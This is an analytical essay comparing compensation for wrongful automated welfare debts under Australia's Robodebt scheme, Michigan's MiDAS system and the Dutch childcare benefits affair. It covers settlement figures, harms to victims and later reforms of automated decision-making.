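A government that has wrongly billed people may owe them restitution, interest, and damages for further harm. Lawyers and administrators also need to be paid, sometimes from the same fund as the victims. Published totals often combine all these amounts, and the usual total for Robodebt also includes debts that nobody paid.

### What the A$2.4 billion for Robodebt includes

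After the Federal Court approved a second Robodebt settlement on 23 June 2026, SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Gordon Legal, the law firm that ran the class action, had earlier presented the same sum as financial redress for victims, according to SBS News' *$548.5 million*. Neither description is right. The court's figures reach that total only if they are added up like this:

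| Part | A$ million | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 751 | Restitution of money people had paid |
| Cancelled debts | 1,012 | Demands the government gave up |
| First settlement | 112 | Mainly a substitute for interest |
| Second settlement, compensation fund | 475 | Damages, before the litigation funder's share |
| Second settlement, administration | up to 60 | Cost of assessing and paying claims |
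| Second settlement, legal costs | up to 13.5 | Lawyers' bills for the court cases |
| Total | 2,423.5 | |

By Information Age's calculation, the two settlements provide A$587 million in compensation. Total redress would be A$2.35 billion without the legal and administration costs, so the lawyers' figure seems to include money that no victim will receive. The lawyers' figure also overstates the cost to the government, which had no right to the refunded money or the cancelled debts. The two settlements cost the government at most A$660.5 million.

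The total has also grown. In November 2020 Gordon Legal put the benefit to its clients at more than A$1.2 billion, in a statement reproduced in LawFuel's *RoboDebt Class Action Settles At Court Door For $112 Million* (2020). That matches the sum of the A$721 million in refunds the government then expected to pay, the A$398 million in debts it spoke of dropping, and the A$112 million settlement. About half of the increase since then comes from the court's much higher figure for cancelled debts, and most of the rest comes from the second settlement.

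### The first Robodebt settlement

The class action began in November 2019 with claims for restitution and negligence damages, including damages for distress. The government settled for A$112 million without admitting liability, and the court approved the settlement in June 2021. Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* records that the agency paid it out in September 2022, on top of the refunds.

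The payments worked much like interest. People who had repaid more, and had gone without their money for longer, received larger shares, according to Services Australia's *Explaining class action settlement payments* (2022). If shares were simply proportional to amount and time, someone who repaid A$3,000 and waited two years for a refund would get six times as much as someone who repaid A$1,000 and waited one year (3,000 × 2 against 1,000 × 1). About 400,000 people were eligible, for an average of roughly A$280 each before any legal costs.

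Basing compensation on the amount of money and the time people were without it was easy to administer because the agency already held the dates and amounts, but it ignored most of the harm. Felicity Button, who became one of the lead applicants, was paying off an alleged debt at A$20 a week when a debt collector took A$11,571 from her bank account in September 2017. She found out when her card was declined at a doctor's appointment. The payment covers the loss of that money for a few years, but not the consequences of being without it. People who had suffered badly over a debt but never paid any of it received nothing.

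In return for the A$112 million, the class members released the government from the claims in the case, including those for distress.

### How the Royal Commission reopened the case

The Royal Commission made thousands of documents public, many of which the class action's lawyers had never seen. The documents suggested that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, or had not cared whether it was. This supported a new claim, misfeasance in public office. To win, the class members would have had to show that:

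- an official did something beyond their lawful power;
- the official did it while claiming to carry out public duties;
- the official knew it was unlawful and likely to harm people, or was recklessly indifferent to both;
- it caused the harm.

In September 2024, more than three years after the first settlement, two class members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for permission to appeal against its approval. They argued that the judge would not have approved A$112 million if he had seen the new documents. The court set aside four days in August 2025 for the hearing, but the two sides agreed on a new settlement through mediation in July.

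No court decided the appeal, although news reports often describe it as successful. Beach cancelled the 2021 orders with both sides' consent. He thought misfeasance was not easy to prove against individual officials, but that if the class members had proved it, making the government liable for its officials' actions would have been "smooth sailing". He considered the case strongest from 2017 onwards, when the problems with the scheme were well known.

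Christopher Rudge, who researches welfare law at Sydney Law School, told SBS News that the government was paying to avoid a public trial. The settlement does mean that no court will rule on whether the officials committed misfeasance, but a trial could have taken years, and the class members might have lost. The new compensation fund is more than four times the size of the first settlement, although the government's conduct was the same. When the lawyers first settled, they lacked the evidence that made their case valuable. They got it only because a later government set up an inquiry with the power to demand it.

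### Who gets what from the second settlement

Most people can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. The fixed payment depends on what happened to their debt.

| Person's situation | Fixed payment | Proof of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Paid towards a debt based on averaging | A$1,750 | Not needed |
| Had an averaged debt recalculated, and had paid more than the new amount | A$1,750 | Not needed |
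| Had an averaged debt but paid nothing | A$1,000 | Needed |
| Had an averaged debt recalculated, and had paid no more than the new amount | A$1,000 | Needed |
| Had a debt based only on information they sent in after a Robodebt letter | Nothing | – |

People who replied to the first letter with their payslips miss out on compensation, as they did on the refunds. Five people objected to this exclusion. Beach thought it was fair because the department had never raised an unlawful debt against this group, but they had still received the same misleading letters and had to search for the same old documents.

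In an individual assessment, people can claim for further financial losses. They can also claim up to A$20,000 for distress and similar harm that followed from a financial loss or physical injury, and up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. Aggravated damages, for harm made worse by the government's conduct, have no upper limit. The settlement includes a new group, people who became psychiatrically ill after the death of someone close to them, where a Robodebt had contributed to the death. This group must go through an individual assessment.

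About 125,000 people registered, so the A$475 million averages A$3,800 each, but few people are likely to receive close to that. After the litigation funder's A$35 million and some smaller payments, about A$440 million remains, or A$3,520 each. If 100,000 people took A$1,750 and the other 25,000 had their claims assessed, the second group would share A$265 million, an average of A$10,600. Their average could be lower, because any money left over goes back to the government. If the assessed claims exceed the fund, Gordon Legal will reduce them all by the same proportion, but the evidence before the court suggested that it could pay them almost in full.

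The class action had up to 471,000 members, and only about a quarter of them registered. In 2022 most people were paid their share directly into their bank accounts, but this time everyone had to register. One objector warned that many class members were vulnerable and unlikely to realise this. The court accepted late registrations and readmitted 531 people who had opted out.

### Costs, tax and the date of payment

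The government will pay up to A$60 million, about A$480 per registered person, for running the settlement scheme. Gordon Legal is doing this work, which some class members saw as a conflict of interest. According to Lawyers Weekly's *Australia's largest class action settlement to be assessed despite objections* (2025), the court overruled the firm's objections and appointed a contradictor, a lawyer who argues against what the parties propose. Justice Beach nevertheless gave the firm the work without putting it out to tender. The firm has to report its costs every quarter, and again to the court when it has spent 80 per cent of its A$56.9 million estimate.

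The funder, Omni Bridgeway, had partly funded the appeal in return for a share of the proceeds. It asked for A$71 million and is challenging the decision to give it about half of that (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). There appears to be no ruling yet. If the funder wins, the other A$36 million would presumably also come from the compensation fund. Fixed payments should stay the same, but people with assessed claims could get less. If the fund has money to spare, the government would get less back instead.

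The government has promised that nobody will lose part of their compensation to tax or lower benefits. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* (2026) says that new laws will exempt the payments from tax, from benefit income tests and from rules that let agencies recover money from people who receive compensation. The government planned to change the benefit rules first and the income tax law by mid-2027, so some people may be paid before the tax exemption is law. Even with the exemption from income tests, people who save the money still have to tell Services Australia about changes to their bank balance and assets, which can affect their benefits.

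In October 2026, Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* listed fixed payments as expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and payments for individual assessments as starting in mid-2028. No payment appears to have been publicly confirmed so far. A person who got a debt letter in late 2016 and chose an individual assessment could wait nearly 12 years for damages.

### Michigan: from 40,000 people to 3,206

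Michigan's unemployment agency initially estimated that MiDAS's automated fraud findings had affected at least 40,000 people. Only 3,206 of them shared the US$20 million settlement of the *Bauserman* class action.

Much of the reduction came from a filing deadline. Michigan law gave people six months to bring this kind of claim against the state, and Grant Bauserman and two other men sued in September 2015. The state argued that the six months began with the agency's fraud notices, which would have ended the case. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that they began when the agency first took someone's money. Under that ruling, Bauserman and one of the other men, Teddy Broe, had sued in time, but the third had not. The ruling also excluded everyone whose wages or tax refunds the agency had first seized before 9 March 2015, by which time MiDAS had been issuing findings for 17 months. That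 left 8,205 people, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024).

The case went back to the Supreme Court over whether the men could get damages. Michigan's constitution forbids the state to take property without due process (a fair procedure), but does not explicitly allow people to sue for damages when it does. In July 2022 the court ruled that the men could sue, because they had no other adequate remedy. The legislature set aside US$20 million that September, and the two sides announced their settlement in October. The Court of Claims gave final approval on 29 January 2024, with payments due by the end of March (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims in Bauserman v. State*, 2024).

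Of the 8,205 people who qualified, 61 per cent did not claim. The seizures had happened about eight years earlier, so many of these people may have moved or never heard about the settlement.

The fund grew to nearly US$21 million with interest. The lawyers received about US$6.6 million, and US$13.2 million remained for class members after other fees. About US$8.8 million of this was for money the agency had seized, with any surplus split equally. The other US$4.4 million went to 969 people for hardship such as bankruptcy or eviction. The US$13.2 million averages about US$4,100 each across 3,206 people, although the individual averages that MIRS reports do not quite match these totals.

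Michael Pitt, one of the lawyers, told Bridge Michigan (2024) that every member would get back more than 100 per cent of their losses. This was possible only because so few people claimed. If all 8,205 had shared the US$8.8 million, each would have received about US$1,070. That would probably have been less than they had lost, since the average award for seized money alone was US$1,923. Everyone outside the cut-off got nothing from the settlement, though some had received refunds when the agency reviewed its findings.

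The judge heard one objector, Nakeya Brown. The authorities had first seized her tax refund in April 2015, after the cut-off, but an administrative judge had ruled that she was not entitled to benefits because she had left her job voluntarily, which she denied. The court had no power to reopen that ruling, and she received nothing.

### What Dutch parents received

The Dutch payments are much larger. Recognised parents received about €40,400 on average after a full assessment, according to the Tweede Kamer answers of March 2026. Since about 60 per cent got only the flat €30,000, the other 40 per cent must have received about €56,000 on average. Nearly 1,900 parents received over €90,000.

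These sums combine restitution with compensation, so they are not directly comparable with the Australian settlements, which were paid in addition to refunds. When members of parliament asked how often the €30,000 had exceeded a parent's actual loss, the ministry gave only the 60–40 split.

The government also cancelled €1.06 billion that parents owed to public bodies, and paid private creditors on behalf of 15,502 parents, an average of €13,921 per parent. Without this help, creditors could have taken much of the compensation. By the end of 2025 the government had also paid 115,368 children of these families an average of about €7,000 each.

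### Claiming for further damage

Parents who lost more than UHT's assessment covered, for example because they had to give up a job or sell a house, can claim for the rest. About 19,000 had applied by mid-March 2026, two weeks before the deadline for many of them. Only about 3,300 had finished. There have been three routes:

- **CWS**, the Commissie Werkelijke Schade ("actual damage committee"), examines each parent's losses individually. About 7,000 parents in its queue had yet to choose a route in March 2026, and the government was offering many of them the other two.
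- **SGH**, the foundation Stichting (Gelijk)waardig Herstel, starts with the parent's own story. Its staff turn this into a factual account, and an analyst values the damage using a common framework agreed with the state. The parent and the state then sign a settlement.
- **MijnHerstel** ("my recovery") is an online service. Parents go through the areas of their lives one by one, select the kinds of damage they suffered and add explanations or documents. At first its staff had trouble handling claims for lost income.

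SGH and MijnHerstel both use standard amounts for at least some kinds of harm, so neither bases compensation entirely on individual assessment. The government was also setting up a separate calculation for complicated cases.

The average SGH settlement since summer 2024 was over €76,000, after subtracting any part of the €30,000 flat payment that exceeded the parent's original losses. For example, if UHT calculated a parent's losses at €12,000 but paid her €30,000, the surplus would be €18,000. If SGH then valued her further damage at €60,000, she would receive another €42,000. For parents with large claims, the flat payment is therefore partly an advance.

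Four in five parents choose SGH, even though it takes about three months to make an offer and MijnHerstel can make one within a month, according to Hart van Nederland (2026). They may expect more money from SGH or want someone to listen to them. Many also have good reason not to trust another government website.

In September 2026, SGH was closing about 300 cases a month, less than half of the at least 675 needed for every eligible parent to have an offer by the end of 2027. The required rate amounts to roughly 10,000 cases over 15 months, which at 300 a month would take until about the middle of 2029. SGH was also behind its own target for 2026, which required nearly 390 a month. About a thousand parents had registered with SGH and then heard nothing about next steps. Palmen set up a taskforce to speed up the work and questioned whether some lawyers were handling too many cases at once.

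### The Dutch budget

The budget for the whole Dutch recovery is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. The government had spent about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025. About €1.7 billion of that went to flat payments and compensation from full assessments, and roughly €0.8 billion went to children. Much of the rest went to other schemes and to running the operation.

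Another €4.3 billion is budgeted from 2026 onwards:

| Purpose | Share | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Further damage to parents and their former partners | 55% | €2.4 billion |
| Other payments, penalties for missed deadlines, and support for families | 20% | €0.9 billion |
| Running the schemes | 25% | €1.1 billion |

The €2.4 billion would pay for about 31,000 awards at SGH's average of €76,000, far more than the number of parents still waiting in March. Some of the money will go to former partners, and later awards may be larger, but Palmen's expectation that the operation will stay within budget still seems reasonable. The operation seems much less likely to meet its end-2027 deadline.

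### Standard sums or individual valuation?

The Dutch flat payment was the fastest of these schemes. Thousands of parents had the money within about four months of the cabinet's promise, partly because the government did not need court approval. Robodebt's first settlement also used a simple calculation, but people waited 22 months after the agreement to be paid. Australians who choose individual valuation will wait more than a year longer than those who take a fixed payment.

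A standard sum overpays people with small losses and underpays those with large ones, unless they can ask for more. Australia and the Netherlands both let people ask, but an Australian has to choose between the fixed payment and an individual assessment, whereas a Dutch parent could have a full assessment without risking the €30,000. The Australian choice is hardest for people with poor records. Suppose someone lost A$5,000 but has only a 50 per cent chance of proving it, and would give up A$1,000 to avoid the paperwork and the bad memories. The assessment is worth 0.5 × 5,000 − 1,000 = A$1,500 to them, so they would do better to take the fixed A$1,750. One objector told the court that many victims had been too poor to see a doctor at the time and so had no medical evidence of how the debt had harmed them.

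The Dutch arrangement avoids this problem but is expensive, because parents have little reason to skip the assessment and the high minimum payment attracted more applications.

Valuing each person's harm individually also takes more staff and lawyers, but the available figures depend as much on how each case was run as on how it valued harm.

| Fund | Total | Left for payments and support | Share |
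|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, second settlement | A$548.5 million | about A$440 million | 80% |
| *Bauserman* | nearly US$21 million | US$13.2 million | about 63% |
| Dutch budget from 2026 | €4.3 billion | about €3.2 billion | 75% |

Michigan's class members lost the largest share to costs because the fund paid the fees of their lawyers, who had worked for more than eight years on a case they could have lost. The share going to Australian class members would fall to about 74 per cent if the funder won its appeal and the government's payment stayed the same.

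It is harder to tell which method victims prefer. Dutch parents gave their full assessment an average of 7.1 out of 10, and 12 per cent gave it a failing mark. That share was 41 per cent among parents who had gone through an objection, but they were already unhappy with their result. The choice of SGH over MijnHerstel suggests that many people will accept a longer wait to tell their story to a person. In Australia, 467 people objected to the second settlement, a tiny share of those who had registered by then, and most of the 467 did not object to its terms. Those who didn't object were not necessarily satisfied, as they may have just wanted the money or not known how to object.

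Australia has gone much further towards standard sums in compensating people for another fault. From 1991 to 2020, Centrelink used income apportionment, which spread income evenly over two or more fortnights when it was unclear when a person had earned it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this unlawful in 2023. The practice may affect 5.5 million debts worth A$4.4 billion, an average of A$800 each. In September 2025 the government introduced a bill to make the old calculations lawful retrospectively and offer affected people A$600, according to Rudge, instead of recalculating their debts. For most people A$600 is probably more than the error, and recalculating millions of old debts would take many years. But people with large errors would lose the right to have them corrected.

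Agencies would do better to pay a modest standard sum automatically to everyone their records show was affected, then let people with larger losses claim the difference without giving up that sum. The Michigan agency could have identified most of the victims from its records, but the settlement paid only those who saw a notice and sent in a claim.

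## Harm that a reversal does not undo

When an agency cancels a false debt, the law treats the person as never having owed it. But by then the person may have borrowed money at high interest, lost a home or become ill, and the cancellation does not undo any of that.

Bank and agency records can prove that the state took someone's money, but it is much harder to prove that the loss caused an illness or a divorce, because people on low incomes often have other troubles at the same time. Much of what is known about these harms comes from testimony, which can show convincingly what happened to one person but not how many others went through the same thing.

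### From a false debt to a lost home

The damage a false debt does depends partly on how long the person can manage without the money. If an agency wrongly deducts €150 a month from a family with €900 in savings, the savings cover the shortfall for six months. A full refund within that time puts the family back roughly where it was.

In the seventh month the family falls behind on the rent or takes out a loan. Refunding the deductions no longer covers its losses, because it also owes fees and interest, but the agency can still cover them by paying those too. If the landlord evicts the family, repayment no longer restores its earlier position, because someone else moves into the home and the children may have to change schools. Compensation can help the family start again somewhere else.

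Few refunds arrived within six months. Australia began its general refunds in July 2020, up to five years after the first Robodebt demands, and many Dutch parents waited longer. A sudden seizure also leaves people no time to adjust, as when a debt collector emptied Felicity Button's account of A$11,571.

Some Australians took out loans, used credit cards or drew on their retirement savings to repay Robodebt debts, according to evidence reported by Information Age. For example, someone who put A$2,000 on a credit card at 20 per cent interest and could not pay it off for three years would be charged A$1,200 in interest, more than four times the average payment from the first class-action settlement. In SBS's *'We're not bad people'*, one woman said she had sent in the information Centrelink wanted, had her debt recalculated and borrowed money to pay it, which left her unable to claim compensation.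 The cause is clear in these cases because people borrowed specifically to pay the debt, but there is no reliable count of such cases.

The *Bauserman* settlement in Michigan provides a partial count of more serious losses. It paid 969 people for hardship such as bankruptcy or eviction, about 12 per cent of the 8,205 who could have claimed. The true number in that group is probably higher, since most never filed a claim. The figure does not separate bankruptcies from lost homes, and it leaves out everyone whose money the agency first seized before the cut-off date. A settlement payment is also weaker evidence of what caused the hardship than a court's finding after a trial.

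A bankruptcy can keep harming someone after the fraud finding that caused it is reversed, because American credit bureaus can report it for up to ten years. A person who went bankrupt in 2015 over a false fraud finding might have seen the unemployment agency reverse the finding by 2017, and still have had the bankruptcy on their credit report when the settlement paid out in 2024. In the meantime, lenders and landlords could have refused them a mortgage or a tenancy because of the bankruptcy, and reversing the fraud finding would not reopen those decisions.

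### Deaths linked to Robodebt

The Royal Commission heard evidence that Robodebt was a factor in the suicides of at least three people, according to Eureka Street. The Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind". Services Australia could not give her a total, and she accepted that it was hard to see how anyone could compile one reliably.

News reports differ in how firmly they link the three deaths to the scheme. BBC's *Robodebt* attributes them to the policy outright, while The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* describes them as appearing to result from debt notices. Holmes wrote of people who took their own lives "because of the despair the scheme caused them", in a passage quoted in National Indigenous Times' *Morrison government was warned "robodebt" would cause harm, especially in Indigenous communities*. Suicide Prevention Australia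 said more cautiously that the scheme had contributed to distress and worsened risk factors for suicide.

Suicide rarely has a single cause, so more careful wording about the scheme's role fits the evidence better. Rhys Cauzzo, who died in January 2017 aged 28, had severe depression and anxiety. The New Daily (2023) reported that debt collectors had been pursuing him for a sum that later turned out to be wrongly calculated. His illness does not excuse the scheme, because an agency that sends demands to hundreds of thousands of people on benefits will inevitably reach many who are already unwell, and it should plan for that.

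Jarrad Madgwick was 22 when he died in 2019. He had been applying for unemployment benefit when he learned that he owed just under A$2,000. His mother, Kathleen Madgwick, who was with him that day, testified to the Commission that the debt notice made him very distressed and that he thought he would get no payment because of the debt, according to Riotact.

Neither death led the government to reconsider the scheme. AAP's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* reports the Commission's finding that individual deaths may have prompted internal reviews of those cases but no wider review of how the departments raised debts. The minister, Alan Tudge, wrote to Cauzzo's mother with the results of the department's investigation, according to The New Daily. Holmes chose not to recommend an apology, saying "an apology by direction is not worth very much".

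### Illness and fear of claiming benefits

Many more people described anxiety, depression or suicidal thoughts. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Psychiatrists argued in a submission that their experiences amounted to trauma, because the pressure was prolonged and came from other people, according to Broker Daily's *Stress, anxiety, and suicide*. This is an expert opinion on the kind of harm Robodebt did, and it doesn't measure how many people became ill. To estimate that, researchers would have to compare the change in recipients' health after the first letter with the change among similar people who never got one.

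Illness also made a false debt more likely. Leanne Heald, who manages mental health programmes at a community service in Canberra, told The Canberra Times that some people could not read a Robodebt letter and start disproving it, and that the anxiety would "paralyse them". When people did not reply, Robodebt averaged their income, so someone too unwell to open the post was more likely to get a wrong debt than someone who could find their payslips and argue. Even people who could prove that they owed nothing found the process stressful and slow, and the Commission had no doubt that others paid because they were in no condition to contest the debt.

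The department's own staff were also harmed. One employee told the Commission that they had heard several suicide attempts over the telephone and were later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder.

Some people in serious hardship told the Commission that they would not ask for welfare again. A refund does little to restore trust when it comes from the agency that sent the false demand. Not claiming may be one of the most expensive effects for these people. Someone entitled to A$500 a fortnight who stays away for ten fortnights loses A$5,000, more than twice the average Robodebt refund. An agency is unlikely to notice, since people who never apply do not appear in its records.

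Button said after the second settlement that the affair had left "irreparable mental health issues". She also told reporters that others had lost family members, divorced or gone bankrupt, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. Her statements about others are weaker evidence than those about herself, though sudden debt could plausibly lead to bankruptcy and divorce.

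### Dutch children placed outside the home

In the Netherlands, the most disputed harm is the separation of parents and children. A court can place a child with relatives, a foster family or an institution if it thinks the child is not safe at home. In October 2021, Statistics Netherlands found that the authorities had placed 1,115 children of affected parents outside the home between 2015 and 2020. A year later its count had passed 2,000, largely because the state had recognised more parents as victims.

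These counts show that the debts and the placements occurred in the same families, but not that the debts led to the placements. Families in the affair were poorer than average and more often headed by a single parent, and such families come to the attention of child protection services more often anyway.

In November 2022 Statistics Netherlands tried to separate the two explanations by matching affected families with similar unaffected ones. It found no sign that the affair had made child protection measures more likely. This is fairly good evidence against a large average effect, but critics questioned whether it could rule out a smaller one or show whether the affair had affected a particular family.

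The study could miss a real effect if it put families in the wrong group. Suppose child protection measures reach 4 per cent of unaffected families, and the affair raises that to 5 per cent among real victims. If a tenth of the comparison families were victims whom the state had not yet recognised, their group would average 4.1 per cent. Suppose also that half of the "affected" families had not been victims, roughly the share that *NRC*'s sources later claimed among recognised parents. That group would average 4.5 per cent. The measured difference would then be 0.4 percentage points instead of 1, and could easily be mistaken for chance. Yet among 20,000 real victims, an effect of 1 percentage point would mean that 200 more families faced child protection measures because of the affair.

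The example does not show that such an effect exists. Researchers would have to read case files to see whether debt, eviction or a parent's breakdown had influenced the court. Even then, it would often be unclear what would have happened without the debt.

Cancelling the debt does not return a child to their parents, whatever led to the child's removal. A court has to decide what is best for the child now. A child who left home at two and is now ten may not remember living with their parents and may think of the foster parents as family. Moving the child back could do further harm, but if the child stays, the parents may lose more years with them in addition to those already lost.

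### Waiting for help

The recovery operation also caused problems. Parents had to describe the worst period of their lives to a case handler at UHT, and often again to an objections committee or to the people valuing their further damage. They could ask their municipality for practical help, but some municipalities had waiting lists, as the junior minister, Sandra Palmen, acknowledged in written answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Ergin (DENK) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2025).

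More than five years after the recovery began, the government was still introducing intensive support for families who could no longer manage their affairs. It expected a national centre for mental wellbeing to open in early 2026. Both would have been more useful if they had been available before most parents went through their assessments.

The member of parliament who asked the questions thought the old distrust and bureaucracy were returning. Palmen disagreed, pointing out that the operation started from the parent's own story and aimed to be generous. She is right that UHT was far more willing to believe parents than the benefits office had been, but this did not shorten the wait. Palmen wrote that long uncertainty can affect how people see themselves and make it hard to believe in a future. She did not say how many parents were affected this way, and the effect of the wait would be hard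 to separate from that of the original debts.

### New debts from a payment pause

The clearest case of harm from the recovery is a pause in debt enforcement that was meant as relief. At parliament's request, the tax administration and the benefits office stopped enforcing the debts of everyone who registered with UHT until UHT had assessed their cases. The pause covered about 100,000 people, around half of whom turned out not to be victims, according to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Inge van Dijk (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), which contains junior finance minister Eerenberg's answers to questions about the pause.

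The pause in debt collection at first covered new debts as well as old ones. People still received tax assessments and demands to repay benefits, with instructions on how to pay, but no reminders or threats of enforcement if they didn't. The recovery law cancelled victims' debts only up to the end of 2020, so they would still owe any unpaid debts from 2021 onwards when the pause ended. People whom UHT did not recognise as victims would also owe their older debts.

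Suppose a recognised parent had to repay €1,200 in benefits for each of the years 2021 to 2023 and left the bills unpaid. When UHT finished her case, she would owe €3,600. Under the standard plan of 24 instalments, she would pay €150 a month, on top of any new bills. Paying each year's debt over twelve months as it arose would have cost her €100 a month. The offices charged no interest on paused debts, so the pause did not increase what she owed, but it did concentrate the payments into a shorter period, after years in which nobody had pressed her to pay.

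Debts could build up faster for people who owed income tax every year and for the self-employed, who also had to pay sales or payroll taxes. Before collection restarted, about 70 per cent of the outstanding debt was more than two years old.

In March 2023 the government narrowed the pause for people who registered from then on, limiting it to debts from 2020 or earlier, the ones UHT might cancel. But more than 59,000 of the eventual 69,600 parents had registered by the end of 2022, so the change came too late for most of them. It was April 2024 before UHT started advising parents to pay new bills while they waited. Collection resumed in stages that same month, and by April 2026 it had restarted for about 64,000 people.

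Before restarting collection, the authorities sent each person a list of debts, then a second letter about four weeks later asking for payment within roughly three weeks. Staff phoned people who seemed financially vulnerable. Eerenberg denied that the debts had come out of nowhere, since the original bills had gone out, but he conceded that it was unrealistic to expect everyone to keep track of them without guidance. Businesses with deferred taxes from the coronavirus pandemic had received a statement every quarter. The government had decided against this for parents because the letters might upset them, but an occasional statement marked "no payment needed yet" would probably have upset them less than several years of debt at once.

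Nobody can say how much the pause added to people's debts. Eerenberg said he could not tell whether they had grown, because the authorities had deliberately removed the UHT label from each person's record when ordinary collection resumed. Removing it was reasonable, given how the tax administration had once used lists of suspects. But officials could see each group's total debts just before the transfer, and could have added them up without tracking anyone afterwards.

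Some of these people would have fallen behind even without the pause. But it is easy to see how the pause encouraged arrears, and more people in Amsterdam and Rotterdam have been seeking help with debts.

The government considered writing off the new debts but refused because a write-off would have no legal basis and would be unfair to people who had paid during the pause. It also rejected longer payment plans because they could leave poor families paying for longer. Under the existing rules, someone who cannot afford the 24 instalments on a benefit debt can pay according to their means. After two years the benefits office stops collecting the rest, except by deducting it from one-off payments for another three years. These arguments are sound, and a general write-off would have been hard to defend when about half the group were not victims. The government's mistake was pausing collection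 of new debts from people who could afford to pay them.

### What an earlier halt would have prevented

The Royal Commission wrote in its overview, reprinted by Tasmanian Times, that stopping or drastically revising Robodebt in early 2017 would have averted "an enormous amount of hardship and misery". The number of people affected later supports this. Even if every discrepancy that staff had processed manually led to an averaged debt, the scheme had reached only about 200,000 people by late January 2017. More than 230,000 of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts would therefore have received their first one after that.

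An immediate halt would have come too late for Cauzzo, who died that same week. Madgwick got his notice more than two years later, so a halt would have spared him the fear of that debt, though nobody can know whether he would have lived.

In 2018 the Australian government extended interest charges to more debts to press people to repay. The minister then responsible, Michael Keenan, also approved a proposal to let officials stop people with Robodebt debts from leaving the country, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Refunding the interest later would not make up for being prevented from visiting a dying parent abroad.

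Faster refunds would mainly have helped people who were still living on savings or had just begun to borrow. They would have done much less for people who were already evicted or seriously ill. Suspending collection as soon as there was serious doubt about the debts would have protected far more people than any later improvement to refunds. The Dutch pause shows that such a suspension should cover only the disputed debts.

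## Keeping the fault from returning

In July 2024, a year after the Royal Commission reported on Robodebt, Services Australia was still cancelling some jobseekers' payments automatically and unlawfully. The agency had stopped treating averaged income as proof of a debt, but that change covered only one method in one programme. To keep similar faults out of other systems, a government needs rules that apply to every system and someone with the power to enforce those rules.

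### Australia's promised law on automated decisions

The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations. One was that the government consider a single legal framework for automation in public services. Another, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, was that a new or expanded body audit automated decisions for technical faults, fairness and bias. By late 2026 Australia had not established either the framework or the body.

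The first recommendation was easy to accept because its wording only required the government to promise to consider a law, as iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* pointed out. The Attorney-General's Department held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025. Seven months later, the department was still "considering the development" of a framework, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing one. In early November the government had not announced when a draft would appear, according to *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* from the Vietnamese news outlet Tin Tức.

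Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would make agencies disclose where they automate decisions, let officials override the software in high-risk cases and give people a fast right of review. The bill was still before the House in November, and private members' bills seldom pass without government support.

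Officials have made one change themselves, through guidance for departments that want new legislation. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) states that a computer system needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision. Departments must consult the Attorney-General's Department before asking for that authority, and Senate committees then check whether the software would make decisions that call for judgement. This should stop a department from automating decisions without telling parliament, but parliament can still grant the power. A 2026 bill to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme would let computers make decisions involving discretion or evaluation, and UTS (2026), a Sydney university, criticised it for having so few safeguards.

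The lack of a general law has already mattered in aged care. From November 2025, a mandatory tool determined how much support an older person could get, using information collected by human assessors who could not override the result. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that people had asked for 834 internal reviews by the time of a Senate inquiry. According to Chaney, the government eventually allowed corrections, but only where a result was "clearly incorrect".

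It is also hard to find out which agencies automate decisions. In January 2026 the information commissioner's office published a study of the websites of 23 agencies that are legally allowed to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did, and none had published a policy on it.

### What happened to the Robodebt officials

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in July 2023. The NACC at first declined to investigate because it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, according to The New Daily's *Anti-corruption watchdog won’t pursue robodebt referrals* (2024). It later decided to investigate, took evidence from more than 40 witnesses and published its report on 11 March 2026.

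The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) found that the deceptions by Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson amounted to serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began and later became prime minister. The NACC attributed his failure to recognise misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’*.

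Prosecutors are unlikely to charge either official, partly because a criminal court could not hear key admissions made during the NACC's investigation. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* noted that the NACC also made no recommendations. The findings came 11 years after Withnell misled his colleagues and nine years after Wilson misled the Ombudsman, so they are a weak deterrent to an official tempted to hide legal advice today.

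### The Targeted Compliance Framework

The cancellations of July 2024 came from the Targeted Compliance Framework, which has penalised jobseekers since 2018 for failing to meet requirements such as attending appointments or applying for enough jobs. Private employment companies set most of these requirements. Someone who fails to meet one without a valid reason gets a demerit point, and repeated failures put the person in a "penalty zone". In that zone, the first failure costs one week's payment, the second costs two weeks', and the third cancels the payment. The person then has to wait four weeks and apply again.

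Until April 2022, officials had to impose these penalties if the jobseeker had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then gave them a choice. For example, if a homeless man missed his third appointment in the penalty zone, an official could decide not to penalise him because four weeks without income would do him too much harm. But according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), nobody changed the computer system or its procedures, so payments still stopped automatically and no official considered the person's circumstances.

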